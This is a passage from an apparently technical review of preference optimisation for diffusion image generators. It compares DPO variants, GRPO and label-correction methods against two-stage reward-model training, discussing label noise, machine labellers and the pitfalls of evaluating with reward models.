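$$D_f(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_x p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\, f\!\left(\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right),$$

where $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the KL divergence. A DPO-style loss exists if the slope of $f$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, assuming that $f$ is smooth and its slope has a limit there. Resistance to displacement requires that the lowest point of $f$ lie at $t = 1$ or above. For the KL divergence it lies at $1/e$. If some uncompared output has at least as high a reward as the compared ones, the partial-penalty optimum therefore cuts every compared output, winners included, to at most 37% of its reference probability. The result does not prove that DPO training ends at this optimum, only that nothing in the loss rules it out.

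Pipano and colleagues choose $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which meets both conditions, and call the method SquaredPO. Its implicit reward is $\beta\log(t)/t$ instead of $\beta\log t$. With $\beta = 1$ and the winner's probability unchanged, DPO reaches a margin of 6 by cutting the loser's probability to about 1/400 of its original value, whereas SquaredPO only needs to cut it to about a quarter. There is therefore less pressure to move the model far during training. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise posts over four passes through the data, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

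With SquaredPO, however, the implicit reward no longer identifies a single policy, because doubling an output's probability gives the same reward as quadrupling it. The formula would also be hard to use with diffusion models, because it contains the probability ratio $t$ itself and not just its logarithm. Denoising errors give only a rough estimate of that logarithm, and an error of 3 in the estimate would change the factor $1/t$ twentyfold.

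## Experiments that compare training with and without a reward model

Experiments can check in several ways whether preference training matches two-stage training. The easiest is to train a generator each way and compare which one's images score higher or please people more. A stricter test uses the implicit reward to rank new pairs of images. If the implicit reward matches the reward behind people's choices, it should rank these pairs about as well as a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. The strictest test compares the two trained policies at the same KL divergence from the reference model, where they should not differ according to the proof.

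Equal average rewards are weak evidence that two training methods produced the same policy, because very different policies can have the same average. In the earlier example of three images with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy has a mean reward of 1.35. A generator that drew the worst image 32.5% of the time and the best 67.5% of the time would have the same mean, but its KL divergence would be 0.68 instead of 0.32. Ranking accuracy can also mislead, since it ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 5 put the images in the same order, but their optimal policy draws the best image 97% of the time instead of 53%.

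The film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues shows how to compare policies that have moved equally far from the reference model. They did 22 training runs, varying how far the language model could move from the reference. Every 100 steps they measured its reward and its KL divergence from the reference, then compared the methods along the resulting curves. Most studies of image generators compare only outcomes, without accounting for how far each model has moved.

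### D3PO with known rewards

When they introduced D3PO, Yang and colleagues tested it on goals that a computer can measure. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce small image files, large image files, or images that score well on the LAION aesthetics predictor. The prompts covered 45 common animals. In each of 400 epochs, the generator made 80 new images. The image with the better measurement won each comparison, and D3PO's loss used only which image won.

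The competing methods used the measured reward directly. DDPO reinforces the denoising steps that lead to high rewards, and DPOK adds a KL penalty to DDPO's loss. Reward-weighted training is simpler and uses the reward as a coefficient in the training loss. Over five random seeds, D3PO performed nearly as well as these methods.

This is good evidence that the order of two images is enough to push a measurable quantity upward, but it can't show that D3PO recovered the reward. The larger file always won, whether by one kilobyte or by a hundred, so the labels carried no information about the size of a gap. If Yang and colleagues had replaced file size with its logarithm or its cube, every comparison would have had the same winner. D3PO's training would not have changed, while DDPO's rewards would have been quite different.

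The methods also optimized different objectives. DDPO has no KL penalty, so its ideal generator would always draw the highest-scoring image. The published curves show reward against the number of image pairs generated, not distance from the reference model, so generators with similar curves could have moved different distances from that model.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. Every label was correct, and each epoch's pairs came from the current version of the generator, neither of which is true when training on Pick-a-Pic.

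### D3PO with human judges

Yang and colleagues then tested goals for which they had no scorer. In each of five epochs, people marked the deformed images among 1,000 generated from the prompt "1 hand". The share of normal hands rose markedly, although some hands were still deformed at the end. A similar test with Anything v5, a generator of anime characters, used 442 prompts derived from game illustrations. Deformities fell quickly at first and then levelled off.

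In the safety experiment, the team used 14 suggestive prompts, such as "provocative art", and generated 1,000 images in each of ten epochs. One person labelled the images and another checked the labels. The trained model consistently produced safe images. The team tracked how often the images were safe during training on a narrow set of prompts, so the results provide little evidence about other requests.

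A broader experiment tested how well images match their prompts. In each of ten epochs, the generator made two images for each of 4,000 prompts, and the choices between them came from 16 people. Five other people then judged images from four models on 300 prompts.

| Model | Share of human preference | ImageReward score |
|---|---|---|
| D3PO | 55.7% | 0.27 |
| Reward-weighted training | 18.7% | 0.17 |
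| No further training | 14.7% | 0.04 |
| Training on preferred images only | 11.0% | 0.08 |

D3PO led by a large margin in human evaluations. But the reward-weighted training it was compared with does not carry out the KL-penalised optimisation in the proof. D3PO therefore beat one simple way of using a reward model, and the experiment does not show how it would compare with full two-stage training on the same choices.

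These tests replaced the reference model after every epoch, so the implicit reward at the end of training measures only what the last epoch changed. An image that became much more likely in the second epoch and stayed that way would have an implicit reward near zero in the tenth. Recovering the reward behind all the feedback would require adding up the implicit rewards from every epoch or comparing the final generator with the original.

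### Online training with a scorer

Since 2025, much of the work on reward-based training has used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The generator makes a group of $G$ images for one prompt, a scorer rates them, and training favours the images that beat the group's average. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) gives the quantity that replaces the raw reward $R_i$ of image $i$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

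*Flow-GRPO* (2025) applies this to flow-matching models, which are related to diffusion models and learn the velocity at which noise should move towards an image. An appendix compares the method with DPO, using the same scorer and group size for both. DPO takes the best image in each group as the winner and the worst as the loser. In the offline version of DPO, the original generator supplies all the images, while the online version replaces the generator that supplies them with the current one every 40 steps.

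Flow-GRPO beat every alternative by a clear margin, and online DPO came second in the comparison on human preference. Online DPO also did better than offline DPO, which is consistent with the coverage argument. Lowering $\beta$ did not always help online DPO, and very small values could make training collapse.

Among these studies, this comes closest to a fair comparison, but it still doesn't test the equivalence. From a group of ten images, DPO would use only two, and it would ignore the size of the gap between their scores. As in D3PO's tests with known rewards, the image with the higher score is always labeled as the preferred one.

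GRPO also departs from the proof, in which two-stage training uses the same $\beta$ for every prompt. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same values of $\hat A$ as scores of 10, 20 and 30. Dividing by the spread has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by it, so prompts whose images get similar scores have a much weaker KL penalty than prompts whose images get varied scores.

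Results from separate papers are even harder to compare. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks by rule whether an image has the requested objects, colours and positions, *ReSC-Flow-GRPO* (2026) reports 0.92 for Flow-GRPO after 4,800 training steps, 0.94 for DiffusionNFT after 1,700, and 0.95 for its own method after 1,800. Reward-free training of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on Pick-a-Pic gives scores of about 0.6. The generators differ, but the larger problem is that the online methods train on GenEval's own rule, while SDXL is trained to match Pick-a-Pic users' taste in pictures, not to maximise its GenEval score.

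Sampling settings can also affect the result. Image generators commonly use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the network's outputs with and without the prompt. *V-GRPO* (2026) turns guidance off for Stable Diffusion 3.5 in both training and testing, because online training largely supplies the same effect. If a comparison used guidance for only one of the methods, part of the measured difference would come from guidance.

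The training budget can also change which method ranks higher. *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method, RPO, with Flow-GRPO on a video generator. RPO was ahead early in training and still ahead after 20,480 generated videos, but Flow-GRPO had overtaken it by the next saved checkpoint, at 40,960.

### Moving the reference model, or removing it

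Some recent methods improve preference training by changing the reference model, which also changes the policy that training should reach according to the proof. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, argue that a fixed reference keeps the generator from exploring. They replace it with the current model every 32, 64 or 128 steps. When they did this without limits, the generator lost its ability to make plausible images. They therefore use denoising errors on a few preferred images to estimate how far the reference has moved from the original generator, and stop updating the reference when the estimate passes a threshold.

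They also give more weight to the early, noisy steps of generation, where implicit rewards are small. Together, the changes raised Diffusion-DPO's win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five automatic scorers, from 69.4% to 78.8% on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. On SDXL the gain was smaller, from 65.1% for the released Diffusion-DPO model to 69.3%.

Most of the improvement came from updating the reference, which by itself raised the win rate to 76.8%. In theory, as with D3PO's epochs, five fully optimised rounds with an updated reference are equivalent to one round with $\beta$ divided by five. But when Kang and colleagues cut $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 and kept the reference fixed, the win rate barely changed, reaching about 69.5%. Their training was probably far from the optimum that the proof describes.

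The difference probably arises because a pair has less influence on the weights as its gap grows. Updating the reference makes the two models identical again, so every gap returns to zero and every pair regains its full influence. Raising the learning rate is a cruder way to move the model further, and a fivefold increase cut the average win rate to 24.4%.

Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*, remove the reference model. They are concerned with reference mismatch, the difference between the images in the preference data and those the reference model would produce. They measured it on five tasks using DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors. Mismatch was smallest for general preference training and largest for personalisation, which teaches a generator to draw one particular object.

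They attribute the harm to an assumption in DPO that both images in a pair come from the optimal policy. The proof doesn't require this assumption, but mismatch can still cause harm in practice, for example by making the forward-noise approximation less reliable.

Their method, MaPO, minimises

$$e^w_\theta - \frac{1}{b}\log\sigma\big(\varphi(e^w_\theta)-\varphi(e^l_\theta)\big), \qquad \varphi(e) = \left(\frac{e}{\exp(e)-1}\right)^{b},$$

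where $e^w_\theta$ and $e^l_\theta$ are the denoising errors on the winner and the loser, and $b$ is a temperature. The first term is ordinary training on the winner. The second asks for a margin between the two images, but $\varphi$ always lies between 0 and 1, so the predicted chance of a choice can never exceed $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. MaPO therefore cannot recover a reward gap larger than one point, and any success it has is independent of the equivalence.

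In tests on culture, safety and cartoon style, MaPO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch between the reference model and the preference data, and training took 15% less time. The judges were vision-language models, which had also filtered the training data. On general preferences, however, Kang and colleagues found an average win rate of 60.2% for the released MaPO version of SDXL, compared with 65.1% for Diffusion-DPO. Dropping the reference model appears to help mainly when the developer wants a generator unlike the original.

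### Can the implicit reward rank new pairs?

Kang and colleagues also ran the ranking test on 5,000 random pairs from the Pick-a-Pic validation set, counting how often the implicit reward was higher for the image people had chosen. The table shows these results alongside each model's average win rate against Stable Diffusion 1.5. Diffusion-KTO is trained on images marked individually as good or bad, and DSPO is the score-matching method described earlier.

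| Method | Average win rate | Implicit reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO (released model) | 67.1% | 48.3% |
| Diffusion-KTO (released model) | 76.5% | 50.7% |
| Training on winners only | 76.8% | 50.7% |
| DSPO | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 78.8% | 60.1% |

Random guessing on 5,000 pairs would usually score between 48.6% and 51.4%. The first four models all raised the images' scores, but their implicit rewards distinguished preferred images from rejected ones no better than chance. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that a diffusion model trained on preferences contains the reward behind them, at least for prompts outside the training data.

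The measurement may explain part of the failure. The test compares denoising errors, which depend on the noise added. Suppose the true difference between two images is a quarter as large as the random variation in its measurement. A test with a single draw of noise would then rank the pair correctly 60% of the time, and one that averaged over 25 draws would do so 89% of the time. The accuracy of 60.1% might therefore understate how well the best model can rank pairs. The accuracy also depends on which reference model is used in the ratio, since that model changed during training.

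Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because explicit scorers can still predict people's preferences from noisy images. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) adds small scoring heads to a frozen generator, FLUX.1-dev, and uses them to rank pairs of heavily noised images. A combination of these heads agreed with people on 70.0% of 54,170 held-out pairs from four datasets. The ten-point gap is only a rough guide because the datasets are different, but the result shows that noisy images retain much of the information about people's preferences.

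The row for training on winners only is a useful control because that method never uses the losing image, so it cannot learn why one image beat the other. It still had a higher win rate than the released Diffusion-DPO model. Pick-a-Pic contains many images from generators better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, and imitating good images makes a weak generator better. A rise in win rate can therefore come from the quality of the data rather than from the comparisons.

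SDXL gives the opposite result, which supports this explanation. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on winners raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 20.54 to 21.18 but lowered that of SDXL from 21.87 to 21.48. Diffusion-DPO raised both, to 20.95 and 22.26. Comparisons seem to help more when the generator is already about as good as the images in the dataset.

### The generalisation gap

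A generator may also do well on prompts like those in its training data and worse on others. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* calls this a generalisation gap and first shows it in a toy problem with eight clusters of points in a plane, four preferred and four rejected. A small diffusion model trained with Diffusion-DPO did not match the ideal distribution, and with long training it collapsed onto a few clusters. In another toy test, *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that DPO, KTO and InPO all pushed many samples away from the surface where realistic samples lie.

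The proposed remedy applies the preferences during generation. At each step, the sampler combines the noise estimates of the reference model and a model trained with Diffusion-DPO:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A weight of $w = 1$ gives the trained model, and a larger weight exaggerates what training changed. The result is roughly a policy proportional to $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p_{\mathrm{DPO}}/p_{\mathrm{ref}})^w$, which is the optimal policy for the model's implicit reward with $\beta$ divided by $w$. In the three-image example, $w = 2$ would raise the best image's share from 53% to 80%. Developers can train briefly, before the model overfits, and then choose how strongly to apply the preferences. Each image takes twice as long to generate unless they train a single model to imitate the combination.

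A variant trains one model on winners and another on losers, then adds the difference between their noise estimates to the reference model's estimate. On SDXL, the released Diffusion-DPO model had an average win rate of 65.2% against the base model, compared with 70.3% for guidance and 70.8% for the two-model variant. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance (63.7%) was no better than Diffusion-DPO (63.8%), but the variant reached 68.8%.

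This closes the generalisation gap for some generators but not for others. The table shows win rates, measured with PickScore, on Pick-a-Pic test prompts and on PartiPrompts, a separate set of 1,632 prompts.

| Generator and method | Pick-a-Pic prompts | PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 71.7% | 64.0% |
| SDXL, guidance | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 76.4% | 67.3% |
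| Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance | 78.3% | 68.0% |

The gap disappeared on SDXL but remained on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Some of the gap may come from the prompts rather than from overfitting to comparisons, since Kang and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 80.0% to 70.5%, for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained only on winning images.

The guidance study also comes fairly close to a comparison at equal distance from the reference. It varies $w$ and plots reward against image variety and against FID, which measures how far the image distribution has shifted. Guidance gave better trade-offs than Diffusion-DPO, but both methods learn from preferences without a reward model, so the curves don't show how two-stage training would compare.

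### Reward models as judges

Most of these results use reward models such as PickScore and HPS to evaluate generators, including those trained without one. How much this matters depends on the claim being tested. For a generator trained on Pick-a-Pic, PickScore is close to the reward model that two-stage training would have fitted to the same choices. A generator that recovered the same reward should score well on PickScore, so it is a reasonable test of that narrow claim.

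PickScore is a poor measure of whether people will like the images, because any bias among Pick-a-Pic users affects both the generator and the scorer. It also gives an unfair advantage to methods that use PickScore as the reward, since they directly maximise the score used to evaluate them. For example, *dFlowGRPO* (2026) used PickScore as the reward for a generator called FUDOKI and raised its PickScore from 20.87 to 23.00. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) adds that visual reward models are especially easy to exploit.

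Testing on scorers not used in training reduces the problem. FUDOKI's scores also rose on five such scorers, and RPO improved an image generator on five measures other than its training reward. But several scorers start from CLIP and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent scorers would be.

The scorers sometimes disagree sharply. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* reports that SPO, which chooses its training pairs with a preference model, beat the base SDXL in 89.4% of cases by PickScore and 96.0% by HPSv3, but only 33.3% by CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. SPO's images may have become more attractive but less faithful to the prompts, and an average over scorers would hide this.

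A reward model can also enter through the choice of data. In *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) present Diffusion-DRO, which learns from good examples and uses the generator's own images as the bad ones. They describe it as free of a reward model, but they used HPS v2 to pick the 500 good examples from Pick-a-Pic. Because of the risk of leakage, they left HPS v2 out of the evaluation and trained some of the competing models on the same examples first. Diffusion-DRO's win rate over Diffusion-DPO, judged by PickScore, fell from 78.4% against the released model to 64.0% against one first trained on the 500 examples.

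Human judges preferred Diffusion-DRO to the stronger version of Diffusion-DPO in 56.7% of comparisons. The automatic scorers gave it a slightly higher average win rate, 59.6%, so they matched human judgment fairly well in this case.

ToPO changes how Diffusion-DPO distributes the training signal from each human choice across the image. Plain Diffusion-DPO treats every part of the picture and every denoising step alike, so if a person chose a picture of a robot because the number on its chest was legible, most of the update goes to regions unrelated to that choice. ToPO adds the same noise to both images and gives more weight to the places and steps where the frozen reference model's errors differ most between them. It then favours regions linked to words in the prompt. When Xu, Li and colleagues kept these weights but assigned them to random places, PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell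 from 21.54 to 21.38. With uniform weights, it fell to 21.24.

On SDXL, ToPO and Diffusion-DPO had almost identical PickScores (22.270 and 22.264), but in a blind test with 16 people and 300 prompts, ToPO won 63.3% of the overall judgments and 70.7% of those on visual appeal. ToPO also scored higher on HPS v2 and ImageReward, while Diffusion-DPO scored slightly higher on the aesthetic scorer.

The human tests of Diffusion-DRO and ToPO compared them only with the base generators and other methods that learn without a separate reward model in the training loop. Neither test included a generator trained by reinforcement learning on a reward fitted to the same human choices, which is the comparison the equivalence is about.

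## Experiments with few, noisy or machine-made labels

Most of the generators described so far were trained on their dataset's labels unchanged. Several studies have instead deliberately corrupted some labels, trained on only a few thousand pairs, or had a model do the labelling. Most of these studies also propose a remedy, and many of the remedies bring back a learned scorer.

### Flipping labels on purpose

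Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, swapped winner and loser in a random share of Pick-a-Pic's pairs and then ran ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score fell from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.05 with 10% flipped, 0.00 with 20% and −0.05 with 30%. SDXL's score fell by a similar amount, from 0.87 to 0.70 with 20% flipped.

The theory roughly predicts how much flipped labels should reduce the improvement. A flipped label reverses the update from its pair. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the average update by $1-2\varepsilon$, whatever noise the labels already contained. If the score rose in proportion to the update, flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels would remove 20%, 40% and 60% of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues report that flipping 20% removed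 52% of DPO's improvement, which implies reductions of about 36% at the 10% flip rate and 68% at the 30% rate. These reductions are somewhat larger than predicted, and the gap is largest at the 10% flip rate.

Adaptive-DPO gives less weight to pairs whose labels look doubtful. It computes each pair's implicit reward gap under the current generator and under running averages of the generator's earlier parameters. A label gets a high doubt score if the gaps tend to contradict it and also vary across these models. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, pairs with higher doubt scores were more likely to have flipped labels.

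Adaptive-DPO needs no outside scorer, but it changes the reward that the generator learns. Some minority labels reflect real differences in taste. When Zhang and colleagues asked 25 people about one pair in the dataset, 18 preferred one image and 7 preferred the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the share of minority votes determines the size of the reward gap. If people prefer an image in 73% of judgments and the method halves the weight of the opposing votes, the preference appears to be 84% and the gap grows from 1 to 1.69. Halving adds 0.69 to every gap, so among three images, the gap between the best and the worst no longer equals the sum of the two smaller gaps.

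### Correcting machine labels with human ones

Random flips are a poor model of a machine labeller's errors, which tend to go in one direction. In *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had people label a small set of pairs and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, label a larger one. Qwen's labels tend to favour images with coherent meaning and consistent style, and give less weight to photorealism than people's labels do.

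Their method, DeDPO, uses the human labels to measure and remove the labeller's errors. For pair $i$, let $z_i$ be 1 if a person preferred the first image and 0 otherwise, let $\hat z_i$ be the machine's label, and let $\Delta_i$ be the implicit reward of the first image minus that of the second. The DPO loss for a label $z$ is

$$\ell(\Delta,z) = -z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

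With $n$ pairs in total, of which $n_h$ have human labels, the DeDPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DeDPO}} = \frac1n\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(\Delta_i,\hat z_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\Big[\ell(\Delta_i,z_i)-\ell(\Delta_i,\hat z_i)\Big].$$

The first sum is the loss on machine labels for every pair, including those that people also labelled. For pairs with both labels, the second sum subtracts the loss on the machine label and adds the loss on the human one. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the two machine terms cancel on average, leaving the loss on human labels, however inaccurate the machine labeller is.

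Suppose that for a certain kind of pair, 70% of people prefer a photograph to an illustration, while Qwen always picks the illustration. DeDPO recovers the 70%. The baseline that Pham and colleagues use treats human and Qwen labels as equally reliable and gives each kind half the weight, so the photograph appears to win only 35% of the time and the order is reversed.

The correction is called doubly robust, a term from causal inference. Its lasting error depends on the product of two errors, one in the labeller and one in the assumed chance that a pair has a human label. Here the developer chooses that chance, so the second error is zero, which makes the product zero. The labeller must not be trained on the same human labels, because it would then reproduce them and the correction would shrink towards zero.

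An unbiased loss can still be noisy. For a human-labelled pair, the formula is equivalent to training towards the label $\hat z_i + \frac{n}{n_h}(z_i-\hat z_i)$. With 1,250 human labels among 5,000 pairs, this label is 4 instead of 1 when the machine prefers the second image and the person prefers the first. Pham and colleagues fill half of each training batch with human-labelled pairs, which reduces the label to 2. Even then, the loss on that pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens, as with the unbiased correction for random flips.

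The value of the machine labels depends on this noise. Suppose training only had to estimate a single average over the pairs, with either image equally likely to be the preferred one. With these batches, adding 3,750 machine labels that agree with people 83% of the time would make 1,250 human labels as precise as about 1,860 human labels alone. At 93% agreement, they would be as precise as about 2,640. Adding labels guessed at random would make them only as precise as about 940, so it would be better to leave those labels out.

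### Results with 1,250 human labels

For the main test, Pham and colleagues took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, kept the human labels on 1,250 and had Qwen label the rest. The table shows two results for each generator on PartiPrompts. "First place" is the share of prompts on which ImageReward ranked a method's image highest among five methods. The fifth method is training on winners only.

| Labels and method | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, first place | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, first place |
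|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human, DPO | 21.76 | 16.0% | 22.57 | 18.7% |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, plain mixing | 21.71 | 19.4% | 22.61 | 19.6% |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.4% | 22.83 | 21.9% |
| 5,000 human, DPO | 21.88 | 26.9% | 22.84 | 22.2% |

DeDPO achieved a higher PickScore than both methods with the same number of human labels, and matched DPO trained on 5,000 human labels. The PickScores are averages over 15 random seeds, with standard deviations below 0.02, which is smaller than the gains. However, the seeds appear to be for image generation. If so, the standard deviations don't include variation between training runs or between choices of the 1,250 pairs.

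Other results make the match with 5,000 human labels less convincing. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model trained with all the human labels scored clearly higher on ImageReward. On a second dataset, HPD v2, the PickScore was 21.61 with 1,250 human labels, 21.69 with plain mixing, 21.71 with DeDPO and 21.61 with 5,000 human labels. Quadrupling the human labels didn't change the score, so PickScore could hardly show whether DeDPO had replaced them. Qwen agreed with people on about 93% of the HPD v2 pairs, compared with 83% on Pick-a-Pic, so there was less bias to correct.

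In the main test, Pham and colleagues used PickScore both to choose the 5,000 pairs and to judge the results. They argue that the selection can't explain the differences between methods, because every method trained on the same pairs. When they repeated the test on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, DeDPO's PickScore lead over plain mixing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shrank from 0.20 to 0.06 (21.75 against 21.69), though it still had a larger share of first places (28.7% against 23.1%). On PixArt-Σ, a generator with a different network design, the PickScore lead was only 0.01.

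About 20 people also compared roughly 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made each image. The table shows how often they preferred the first method named in each column, excluding ties, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | DeDPO against plain mixing | 5,000 human labels against DeDPO | 5,000 human labels against plain mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 57.3% (53.7–60.8) | 53.7% (49.4–57.8) | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |
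| General preference | 54.1% (50.4–57.7) | 54.0% (50.1–57.9) | 56.3% (51.5–60.9) |
| Prompt following | 53.4% (49.0–57.8) | 51.0% (44.3–57.5) | 58.6% (53.0–63.7) |

People preferred DeDPO to plain mixing, but slightly preferred the model trained with all human labels to DeDPO. The evaluation did not include the model trained on 1,250 human labels alone, so it can't show whether people see any benefit from adding corrected machine labels.

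### Fewer human labels and larger pools

Pham and colleagues varied the number of human labels from 100 to 1,250 and had Qwen label the rest of the 5,000 pairs. DeDPO scored higher than plain mixing in every case, and its lead grew with the number of human labels. This fits the theory, because a correction estimated from 100 labels is very noisy. But more human labels did not always raise DeDPO's score. In a separate test with 2,500 human and 2,500 machine labels, its PickScore was 21.85, below the 21.91 it reached with 1,250 human labels.

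They also kept the 1,250 human labels and enlarged the machine-labelled pool, adding pairs in order of PickScore so that quality fell as the pool grew. Plain mixing peaked at 8,800 machine labels and then declined. DeDPO improved slightly up to 38,800 and had declined somewhat by 98,800. The error bound in their convergence theorem loosens when only machine labels are added. One factor in the bound shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ includes the machine-labelled pairs, but another grows as $(n/n_h)^2$. Going from 3,750 to 98,800 machine labels therefore makes the bound about 20 times looser.

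Machine errors can't be the only reason for the decline, because DPO trained entirely on human labels also got worse as the dataset grew from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs. In theory, more comparisons should make the reward estimate more precise if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. But the added pairs were of lower quality, and if the training schedule stayed the same, the generator also trained on each pair about once instead of 26 times.

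### Random and systematic labelling errors

Pham and colleagues then replaced Qwen with other labellers while keeping the 1,250 human labels. Some were weaker models, one had a deliberate bias towards animated images over photorealistic ones, and others flipped human labels at random. DeDPO scored above plain mixing in every case. Its lead was largest with the model-based labellers and the deliberately biased one, as expected of a method designed for systematic errors.

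Both methods' scores fell smoothly as more labels were randomly flipped. With half the labels flipped, which leaves no information in them, DeDPO reached 21.65 and plain mixing 21.56. Both scores are below the 21.76 that DPO reached with the 1,250 human labels alone. The noise calculation predicts this harm, and Pham and colleagues say they claim no guarantee against it. But the calculation does not explain why DeDPO with CLIP as its labeller scored close to DeDPO with Qwen, even though CLIP also agreed with people only 50% of the time.

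When the generator labelled the pairs itself, plain mixing scored 21.79 and DeDPO scored 21.84. The small gain is consistent with the requirement that the labeller be independent of the human labels.

Label smoothing and a method that guards against the worst plausible mixture of data both scored below DeDPO with Qwen's labels. Neither can measure the direction of a labeller's bias, because neither compares its labels with human ones. The closest competitor, an earlier doubly robust method for language models, reached 21.85 but took more than twice as long to train because it generates new images.

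### Filtering out uninformative pairs

An earlier paper, *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), discarded most of the data, reducing about 850,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs to 5,000. Its method, FiFA, ranks each pair by a language model's rating of the prompt, the prompt's distance from similar prompts, and the difference between the two images' PickScores.

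On Pick-a-Pic's test prompts, the filtered data raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 20.82 to 21.64, while the full dataset raised it only to 21.19. For SDXL the two scores were almost equal (22.76 and 22.73), but training on the filtered data took 18 GPU hours instead of 1,760. People preferred the filtered SDXL model's images in 54.8% of comparisons and the full-data model's in 37.0%.

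The runs differed in their training settings as well as their data. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the run on filtered data used ten times the learning rate and much smaller batches. But FiFA also beat random selection of pairs, so the choice of pairs does seem to matter. Performance fell when Yang, Kim and colleagues kept more than 5,000 pairs, and pairs with small PickScore differences gave the worst results.

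The FiFA paper explains the value of wide reward gaps between paired images with a theorem on the design of experiments, but the theorem assumes that rewards are observed directly, with noise of a constant size. In a comparison, if everyone already prefers one image, another vote reveals little about the size of the gap. In a linear Bradley-Terry model, the pairs that best determine the overall scale of the reward are those where about 92% of people prefer the same image, and wider gaps are less informative. A better explanation for FiFA's success may be that clear preferences train the generator faster. They move it in the same direction each time, whereas labels for a pair that divides people evenly produce updates that cancel on average. In a short training run, that could matter more than an accurate estimate of the reward.

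The filter uses only the size of the PickScore difference, so the human label still determines which image wins. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the generator can express the reward, choosing pairs by their images doesn't bias the gaps. But the filter adds information from outside the 5,000 pairs, because PickScore was trained on hundreds of thousands of human choices, so FiFA is weak evidence that 5,000 labels are enough. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) has the same problem because it uses PickScore to select its 512 training pairs, which are built from professional photographs.

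Filtering the data by prompt ratings also reduced the number of harmful images, such as nudity. After training on the full dataset, the generator made at least 30% more of these images for each of three neutral prompts about women. After training on the filtered data, it made fewer than before any preference training.

### Keeping the labels that scorers agree with

*Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the noise to the label itself. One image may have better composition and the other better texture, but the label marks one of them as the winner in every respect. The paper's method, Semi-DPO, keeps a human label only if PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP score, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor all agree with it. According to the project page, 176,999 of 851,293 pairs (about 21%) pass.

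The generator first trains on these pairs and then relabels the others. At each noise level, the sign of its implicit reward gap gives the new label, and the size of the gap gives the confidence. Only labels above a confidence threshold, which varies with the noise level, enter the next round. The same image can therefore be preferred at the noisy steps that settle composition and rejected at the later steps that add texture.

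On Stable Diffusion 1.5, *Learning from Noisy Preferences* reports a PickScore of 21.31 for Diffusion-DPO. Training on the filtered pairs alone raised this to 21.49, and two rounds of relabelling raised it to 21.95. Scores from MPS, which was not used for filtering, also rose, from 12.74 to 13.04 and then 13.51. On GenEval, Semi-DPO scored 47.3% against 43.0% for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, their GenEval scores were nearly the same (58.4% against 58.0%), and on another test of composition Semi-DPO was worse at colour, shape and texture but better at counting and complex prompts.

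Liu, Li and colleagues support the method with a proof that conflicting labels make the updates vary. If a share $p_a$ of pairs push the generator towards the better value on some quality, by $m_a$ on average, and a share $p_c$ push it away by $m_c$, then the variance of the push is at least

$$p_a\,p_c\,(m_a+m_c)^2.$$

This is correct, but it does not show that the average update is wrong, since DPO needs opposing votes to find the right gap.

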